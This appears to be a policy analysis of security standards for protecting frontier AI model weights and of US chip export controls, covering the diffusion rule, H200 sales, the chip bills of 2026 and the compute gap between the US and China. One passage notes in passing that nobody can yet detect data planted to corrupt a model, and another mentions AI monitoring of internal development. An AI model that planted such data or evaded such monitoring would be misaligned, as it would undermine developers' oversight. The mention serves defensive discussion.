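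Google DeepMind also created a "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The extra measures address insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers, but Security Level 2+ does not include RAND's full list of measures.

Anthropic's commitment has become weaker. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is one of the industry recommendations, and it applies to models that could replace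 the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and to models that could automate AI research. For automated research, Anthropic's own security plans include ambitious research projects and AI monitoring of its internal development.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The company still promises that, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety.

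RAND's study also served as an argument for the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online summary of Anthropic's February announcement, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible". But RAND was writing about level 5, so its judgement does not explain why a company could not commit to level 4.

AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic presents its industry recommendations as what safety requires. If safety does require them, it is presumably not enough for Anthropic to do less.

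A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI set RAND's level 3 as a minimum goal. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The final version of July 2025 dropped the label, but it calls for developers to define the attackers they will defend against, including insiders and outside groups other than states, which is close to RAND's definition of level 3.

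There is less sign of RAND's levels in US government guidance. Most of the borrowing was by RAND, which built federal security standards into levels 3 and 4. The AI diffusion rule briefly controlled exports of some model weights, but an export control is different from a requirement to reach a particular level.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both name RAND's levels in their policies, which is evidence of the second grade that they used the research. But the companies also influenced RAND, which thanks Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, and Vijay Bolina, who led security at Google DeepMind, for contributing ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies in 2023, before RAND's final study. They would probably have made some security commitments without RAND, though perhaps in terms that were harder to compare.

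### The work on level 5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, proposed a national effort to reach the highest security level. The task force that Thiergart helps lead had already started at the Institute for Security and Technology in March of that year. Thiergart described it in *Security* (2025) as a group of about 40 people. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100.

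The task force wants American developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft builds on an existing federal catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would need to add.

Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document, which is a preliminary draft. It leaves some hard problems open. For example, developers bring in huge amounts of outside data, and nobody can yet reliably detect material that a capable attacker has planted in it to corrupt a model.

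The funder's role in this work is unclear. Its documented grant to the institute was for chip export controls, and the institute's page on the task force does not list a donor.

### Objections to stronger security

Google DeepMind cites "costs to innovation" several times in explaining its choice of levels. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but recommends only level 2+ because defenders could adapt after a theft. RAND's experts also disagreed about how much security reduces productivity. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to a few dozen people, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Software that lets researchers use a model but not copy it could reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

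Strict security could favour large companies, because much of its cost does not depend on a developer's size. If level 4 cost $200 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $500 million. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous if stolen.

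RAND excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. But a law that required level 4 for all models with a certain ability would in effect ban developers from releasing them openly. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a US Commerce Department report on open weights, discusses milder options, such as releasing a model to gradually wider groups. Supporters of restrictions argue that they would make it harder for malicious users to adapt models trained on biological data. Google DeepMind allows itself to apply weaker security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

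Security is also less useful if competitors soon match the protected model. If an open-weight model caught up after eight months, even perfect security would delay misuse by only eight months. A defence that takes five years to build would be hard to justify just to delay misuse. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that can automate AI research. The defence would be easier to justify for those models, because a thief could use the eight months to build something better.

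Google DeepMind may also accept weaker protection when it matches what others apply to similar models. That is reasonable for one company, since a thief can steal a similar model from the least secure developer. But if every company followed the same rule, the least secure company's protection would become the standard for all of them.

Even if a model's weights are secure, competitors can catch up by learning the methods used to build it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to cover these methods. They count 44 kinds of attack and point out that an employee can reveal some methods in a brief conversation. Protecting these methods from the most capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would slow research far more than securing the weights.

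### What companies have said about their security in 2026

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at leading developers does not reach level 5 and that, without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

Anthropic has published the most about its own position. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, lists its notable security controls. In August the company disclosed a gap in its access controls and closed it the same day it learned of the problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company reported that nobody had taken model weights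 or reached customer data.

Google DeepMind writes that its security may often exceed the levels it recommends, and that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Its framework does not include the test results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes level 2+ but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

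METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, using some unpublished material from the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This shows that an outside reviewer can disagree publicly with a company, but the review did not cover the protection of weights.

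Anthropic's rules for future reviews do not fill this gap. They require an outside review only when a report covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out important information. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities but need not be experts in computer security. A separate check, about once a year, covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its defences work.

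### Companies or legislatures?

Companies could adopt RAND's security levels without waiting for legislation, and Google DeepMind was using them within a year of the study. But a company can also change its policy quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to maintain adequate security regardless of what its competitors did.

Statutes are slower to change but can bind every large developer at once, which addresses Anthropic's reason for not acting alone. So far, American laws have mainly required disclosure, and California's SB 53 does not set a security level. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, would extend the approach of the California and New York laws nationwide, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

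In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger federal law that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. SB 53 covers such copying only if it leads to death or injury. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal also includes security requirements for weights, independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and penalties for false statements. It would require Anthropic and its competitors to do some of what Anthropic now only recommends.

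Coefficient Giving has invited proposals that include security standards for developers and practices that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement". A legislature could write RAND's goals into law and let companies choose how to meet them, much as Google DeepMind does now. Regulators would then need inspectors with enough access and expertise to tell whether a company had reached level 4 or had only adopted it as policy.

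## What became of the funded policies and groups after the US reversed its chip policy in 2025?

The funded groups lost many of their contacts in the executive branch when President Biden left office in January 2025. Over the next year the Trump administration rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Congress moved toward stricter controls, and by 4 December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Two of the three resemble proposals that funded groups had published years earlier. The groups helped keep those proposals under discussion, but smuggling cases and a scandal at Nvidia gave lawmakers more pressing reasons to act on them.

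### What the diffusion rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president. Earlier chip controls had covered China and countries likely to pass chips on to it, but the framework covered the whole world and added a control on model weights.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could import chips freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, were in the middle tier.

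Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of processing performance to last through 2027. The unit is the performance score from the 2022 chip controls. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the quota works out as:

8 × 1,979 = 15,832 per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS estimated that these would have cost about $1.25 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the quota as large enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, but predicted that India would exhaust it quickly.

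CSIS writes that the rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 operations. The quota alone would not have guaranteed that, because a government that put all 49,900 chips into one cluster and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. But few governments would give one project every advanced chip in the country for two months. The quota was also not due to grow before 2028, while American companies could keep building at home without limit.

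CSIS also points out that 50,000 H100s do the same amount of computing as about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s. A country's computing allowance would therefore have stayed the same as chips improved, but the country would have fallen behind others.

A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national quota. The Carnegie Endowment warned that one company could set up several shell companies to import more. Thirty shell companies could have bought about 51,000 chips, more than the whole quota. Carnegie suggested lowering the limit to around 300 chips and doubling it each year for three years.

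### Conditions on data centres and weights

Large companies could exceed the quotas if they accepted a long list of conditions. An American cloud company could build throughout the middle tier with a single authorisation, but it had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and its closest partners combined. It could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 250,000 in the middle tier, but only 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

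Companies based in middle-tier countries could apply for a separate authorisation covering about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. They had to show that they were reducing their reliance on Chinese suppliers, which was expensive for firms that had built their networks with Chinese equipment.

The American companies' authorisation came with 19 requirements, from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. The strictest, which protected model weights, required operators to limit how fast data could leave their systems and restrict how outside software could interact with a model. Operators also had to notify the US government when they trained an advanced model.

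The weights of the most powerful closed models also became subject to export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies could not store them in embargoed countries and could export them only to organisations headquartered in favoured countries, under strict security. The controls did not apply to published weights. CSIS saw this as an incentive for middle-tier countries to turn to open models, where China was the largest contributor.

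### Did funded researchers design it?

Parts of the rule resemble earlier work by funded groups, which is evidence of the first grade. RAND and CNAS had both proposed screening cloud customers, and RAND had also proposed the 10^26 threshold and limits on outgoing data.

There is little evidence for a stronger claim. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the rule the product of "a broad interagency process", so officials from several departments were involved. Nothing comparable to the drafts RAND staff gave the White House for the 2023 executive order has surfaced. Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, published a guide to the rule within days of its release, but explaining the finished rule is not evidence that he helped design it.

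Nor did every funded researcher support the approach: Janet Egan's 2025 report for CNAS criticised broad export limits.

### Why allies and companies objected

Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the rule put all four in the middle tier. India and Israel complained too. The rule let governments negotiate larger quotas but did not set out a way to move up a tier, and CSIS compared this to telling a country that it was "not allowed to try".

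Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cites projections that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken the 7% limit. An Oracle executive attacked the rule in a series of blog posts.

Poland had a stronger case than Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment judged that Poland, Israel and several other excluded partners presented little risk of smuggling. In Malaysia, Chinese companies were leasing much of the new capacity, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to rent 628 megawatts by 2027. A rule meant to keep compute away from China had to address that leasing, though the 7% limit was a crude way to do it. Carnegie thought the limit added little security beyond the other conditions and wanted it removed.

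### From rescission to H200 sales

The quotas never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May it announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a replacement.

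The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In July 2025 it agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20, reversing a licence requirement it had imposed that April. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. The chip does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a performance score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which BIS would have required advance notice of sales of such a chip.

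In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics questioned whether this was legal, because the export control statute bars the government from charging fees for licences. The deal also weakened the argument that the controls were purely about security, since the government now earned money whenever it approved a sale.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% share of the sales. The H200's total processing performance is 15,832, the same as the H100's and almost seven times the H20's. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule providing for case-by-case review.

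ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports House Foreign Affairs Committee figures showing that BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

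The approvals came to more than 17 times the three-year quota that the diffusion rule would have given India, and more than six times CNAS's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. But an approval is not a completed sale, and Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November 2026 that they had stopped.

On 16 November the administration tightened one part of the policy through a new BIS rule. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries' data centres, which the controls on physical exports did not prevent. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that exporters need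 licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get them.

The Carnegie Endowment had predicted something like this in May 2025. Smuggling through Southeast Asia had followed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and Carnegie expected further controls to move the trade again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's inclusion fits that prediction, but it is awkward for Egan, who had named Brazil one of six priority partners for American compute.

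The new rule also brings back the vetting of cloud customers, an idea the funded groups have long discussed. But the rule came days after a public row over Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing Nvidia chips may have gone to China. That row explains the rule's timing much better than papers several years old.

### How the groups responded

CNAS, IAPS and RAND all have documented grants from the funder, and the reversal did not end that support. CNAS's 2025 grant was larger than its previous one. IAPS received its largest grant in April 2025, before the rescission, so it can't have been a response to it. RAND's documented technology gifts fell by about four-fifths between 2024 and 2025, but nothing on the grant pages links the fall to chip policy.

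CNAS and IAPS put more emphasis on enforcement. A month after the rescission, CNAS published the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, which it had produced with IAPS. Enforcement suited the new political conditions because an administration that wanted to sell more chips abroad could still object to smuggling. Both groups had already worked on enforcement, so the reversal made their existing work more useful to them than it had been under Biden.

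This emphasis on enforcement did not address the chip sales that the government had approved, which in early 2026 were much larger than the estimated smuggling. Anyone who wanted to stop the H200 sales had to persuade the president or change the law.

RAND's output was more varied. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, argues that the United States is wrong to treat AI as a sprint with a finish line. It calls for a national strategy to spread the technology's use, which it compares to a marathon. The funder had supported the centre, yet the paper rejects the idea of a short, decisive race, on which much of the support for chip controls depends. RAND paid for the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and did not name the donors.

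Two other organisations took a larger part in the public argument. The Institute for Progress employs Tim Fist, co-author of the CNAS smuggling papers, and Saif Khan, formerly of CSET, who joined after leaving the government. In December 2025 the institute published an analysis warning of the consequences of selling the H200 to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies directly for chip restrictions. Neither organisation received any of the $204 million in grants from the funder, so the grant records give no reason to credit the funder with their work on chips.

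The people who had worked on chip policy under Biden now needed support from Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress. They found it among members who wanted a harder line on China. Senators Tom Cotton and Jim Banks and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored chip bills, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, defended one of them.

These allies wanted similar laws for different reasons. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, spoke of a race with China and told a hearing that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the same hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress needed to rein in AI development. This matters for a funder that hopes to gain time for safety work,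 because lawmakers who support a law to win a race may not want American developers to use their lead that way.

### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

The first big test in Congress was the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Banks and Warren supported it. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, which passed in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20 (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025).

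Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. In September 2025 it said the diffusion rule was "based on doomer science fiction" (a "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe) and accused unnamed pundits of misleading Congress about the supply of chips. White House officials were making similar attacks on effective altruism, the movement the funder is associated with.

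The label fits some of the funder's motives, since its AI grants are meant to reduce catastrophic risks, but it describes the GAIN AI Act poorly. A senator who didn't believe that AI threatens humanity could still support the bill because American companies were waiting for chips, or because the Chinese army might use them. The attack was therefore aimed more at the sponsors' allies than at the bill's contents.

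Nvidia had more direct ways of influencing Congress. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, after Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. Banks later told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Banks was not neutral, but if his figure is right, Nvidia spent over seven times more on this one campaign than the funder had given since 2019 in grants that named compute or AI security, excluding the doubtful Pattern Labs grant.

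### Three bills in one defence bill

Supporters tried again in 2026 with three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January and the Chip Security Act in March. The third, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines. The table compares the bills' negotiated terms, as Faisal describes them, with earlier proposals from funded groups.

| Bill | Main effect | Earlier proposal | Match |
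|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access and lets Congress block other licences | Screening of cloud customers (CSET, 2021; RAND and CNAS, 2023) | Remote access only |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Chip registry and inspections (CNAS, 2023); location checks (CNAS and IAPS, 2024) | Close, but less strict |
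| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools, with 150 days for partner governments to align their rules | Equipment controls agreed with allies (CSET, 2021) | Close |

The Blackwell ban would mainly make an existing restriction harder to lift. By CSIS's conversion, a B200 scores about 2.3 times as high as an H100, or roughly 36,000. Under its January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications case by case only for chips scoring below 21,000, so a B200 already faces a presumption of denial. A president can relax a BIS rule at any time, as Trump did for the H200, but would need Congress to repeal a statute.

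For less powerful chips such as the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. If this required a resolution that the president could veto, as it does for foreign arms sales, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

The MATCH Act is the closest to CSET's original programme, but Khan wanted to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join the controls, while the bill would give them a deadline. Negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted tools in China. The companies would instead need American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

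In mid-July 2026, senators were reported to be planning to include all three bills in their version of the defence bill. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month the House passed its own defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate's version had got no further than the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

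Opponents of the chip bills wanted Congress to leave them out of the defence bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that including them would harm the chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", so the administration was not asking for new laws either.

Scott's endorsement on 3 December mattered because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed.

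The bills were still not law on 4 December, when negotiators had yet to release the final text of the defence bill, which both chambers would then have to pass. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage a year earlier, but in 2026 the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the chip bills. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the programme that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted more military spending. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

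### Research, smuggling cases or scandal?

In November 2026 Huang resigned after scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The episode brought national attention to an investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed's supply of chips. On 3 December senators authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

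The scandal can explain only part of the bills' progress, because in July, four months before Huang resigned, senators were already planning to put all three in the defence bill. But Scott endorsed them only after the scandal broke, just before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. The scandal probably removed the last obstacle to the bills.

The smuggling prosecutions may have influenced Congress more than CNAS's research did. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips was six months old when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act in December 2025, so the research had not been enough to overcome Nvidia's opposition. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced the Supermicro charges and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. The comparison is imperfect because the bills differ and the H200 sales had also angered many lawmakers in the meantime. Still, prosecutors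 could name defendants and shipments, while CNAS had only a simulated estimate with a very wide range.

In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott mentioned smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. Funded groups had written about all three for years, but by then these topics had also appeared in indictments and newspapers, and Scott did not credit any think tank.

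The groups contributed most clearly to the contents of the bills. Congress could not have designed a system for tracking chips, or worked out which Dutch and Japanese machines China can't replace, in the three weeks between Huang's resignation and Scott's endorsement. CSET, CNAS and IAPS had published work on both subjects long before. That is still evidence of the first grade for most of the three bills, and it is weakest for the Blackwell ban, which Nvidia's critics in Congress wanted most. Republicans who opposed selling advanced chips to China would probably have proposed that ban without the groups' help.

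Nvidia changed its position during the controversy. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but he told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". His statement supports the general claim in the CNAS and IAPS research, but not its numbers. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that it would require overseas companies that rent out its chips to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The software can support US government audits, so some of Nvidia's foreign customers may have to accept tracking whether or not the Chip Security Act becomes law.

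## Have the export controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, yet the best Chinese models trail the American leaders by only about three to nine months. For a supporter who worries about catastrophic risk, success could mean less compute in China, weaker or later Chinese models, or more time for safety work. Researchers have reasonable estimates of the effect on compute, rougher estimates of how long the controls delayed Chinese models, and almost no evidence on whether anyone gained time for safety work.

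### The compute gap

The most detailed estimate comes from an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). It found that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI site in the world.

Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus and measured the cooling units on its buildings. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling shows roughly how much power the servers can draw. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other four zones could supply 286 megawatts, and signs such as water vapour and spinning fans suggested that three of them were running.

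To work out which chips were inside, they matched the dates when the buildings opened with estimates of Huawei's sales four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, roughly 1.1 million, so Horinger's total could be from 3% to 12% of that.

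Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though the country could have many smaller ones. Estimates of national capacity also show a large gap. *America and China*, by Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency, puts American capacity at about seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes five.

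Chinese factories are not closing this gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million that are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. According to the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress puts Huawei even lower, at 1% to 2% of American output.

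Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The lithography controls matter too, because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC.

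### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

Chinese companies would have less compute even without the controls, because they spend less. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. According to AI Futures Project, public reports suggest that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones that year. The group tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies 60% more than it would without the controls. Together, these figures imply that American companies could buy:

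without the controls: 4 times as much compute as Chinese companies

with the controls: 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much

On these assumptions, the controls cut the compute Chinese companies could buy by more than a third, but their smaller budgets explain more of the gap.

The calculation may understate the effect, because Chinese companies can't get all the chips they want even at the higher price. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Chinese companies might also have spent more on chips if better ones had been available.

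### How far behind are the models?

Wang puts the American lead over China at six to nine months, while AI Futures Project puts it at three to six. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lead could reach nine months.

Scores on a popular leaderboard suggest a smaller gap. Stanford's AI Index found that DeepSeek's R1 matched the best American model in February 2025 and that Anthropic's top model now leads its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. *US vs China*, a website that collects such figures, traces the 2.7% to the March 2026 rankings on Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time on Arena's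 scale. But people comparing short answers may not notice how models differ on long, difficult tasks.

The delay between American and Chinese models has not clearly grown since the start of 2025. In July 2025, Egan noted that DeepSeek's R1 had come out a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well, but expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold. A year later, Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

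A simple model shows how a severe shortage of compute can cause only a short delay. Suppose that training compute doubles every six months in both countries, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and that Chinese developers train with a seventh of the American compute. They are then 2.8 doublings behind, since 2^2.8 ≈ 7. Each month, extra chips make up a sixth of a doubling and better methods an eighth:

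2.8 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 9.6 months

A 60% rise in the price of compute is worth 0.68 of a doubling, so it adds much less:

0.68 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 2.3 months

If the controls delayed Chinese AI models by only two or three months, nobody could detect it reliably, because estimates of the total delay differ by more than that. The model also assumes that each country's largest training runs grow in line with its total compute, and it leaves out anything Chinese developers learn from American AI models.

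The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for penalties on such copying, but if it is right, Chinese developers might be much further behind without American models to copy. The small gap between Chinese and American models would then be poor evidence that chips don't matter.

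RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that comparing models misses most of the American advantage. It predicted that China would match American models that year, but that the larger American stock of chips would still matter greatly for the economy. A country that can run several times as many copies of an equally good model still has an advantage.

### Three readings of DeepSeek's success

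DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 27 months after the first chip controls. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had matched OpenAI.

Others replied that the controls had not yet taken full effect. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 1,000 graphics chips in 2019 and later spent heavily on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them big technology firms, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Until late 2023, Nvidia could also legally sell China the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. At 40% of their maximum speed, 2,000 H800s could have performed the 3.3 × 10^24 operations needed to train V3, R1's base model, in about seven weeks. Earlier experiments would have needed more compute.

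The third reading is that the shortage forced DeepSeek to become efficient. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how Chinese companies adapted, for example by processing many users' requests together and splitting the stages of producing an answer between machines. But Egan thinks R1's efficiency was in line with existing trends. At the rate of improvement Egan cites, a developer four months behind the leader needs about 30% less compute even without a shortage.

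DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (Hashim 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*). This is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips, though Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted. He made the remark before R1 came out, so it does not explain R1's success.

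The second reading fits the dates best and is compatible with part of the third. It explains Kimi K3 less well, because that model appeared almost four years after the first controls, when Chinese developers had other ways around the shortage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and writes that the US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026.

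### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already serving V4.1 Flash users on a large scale.

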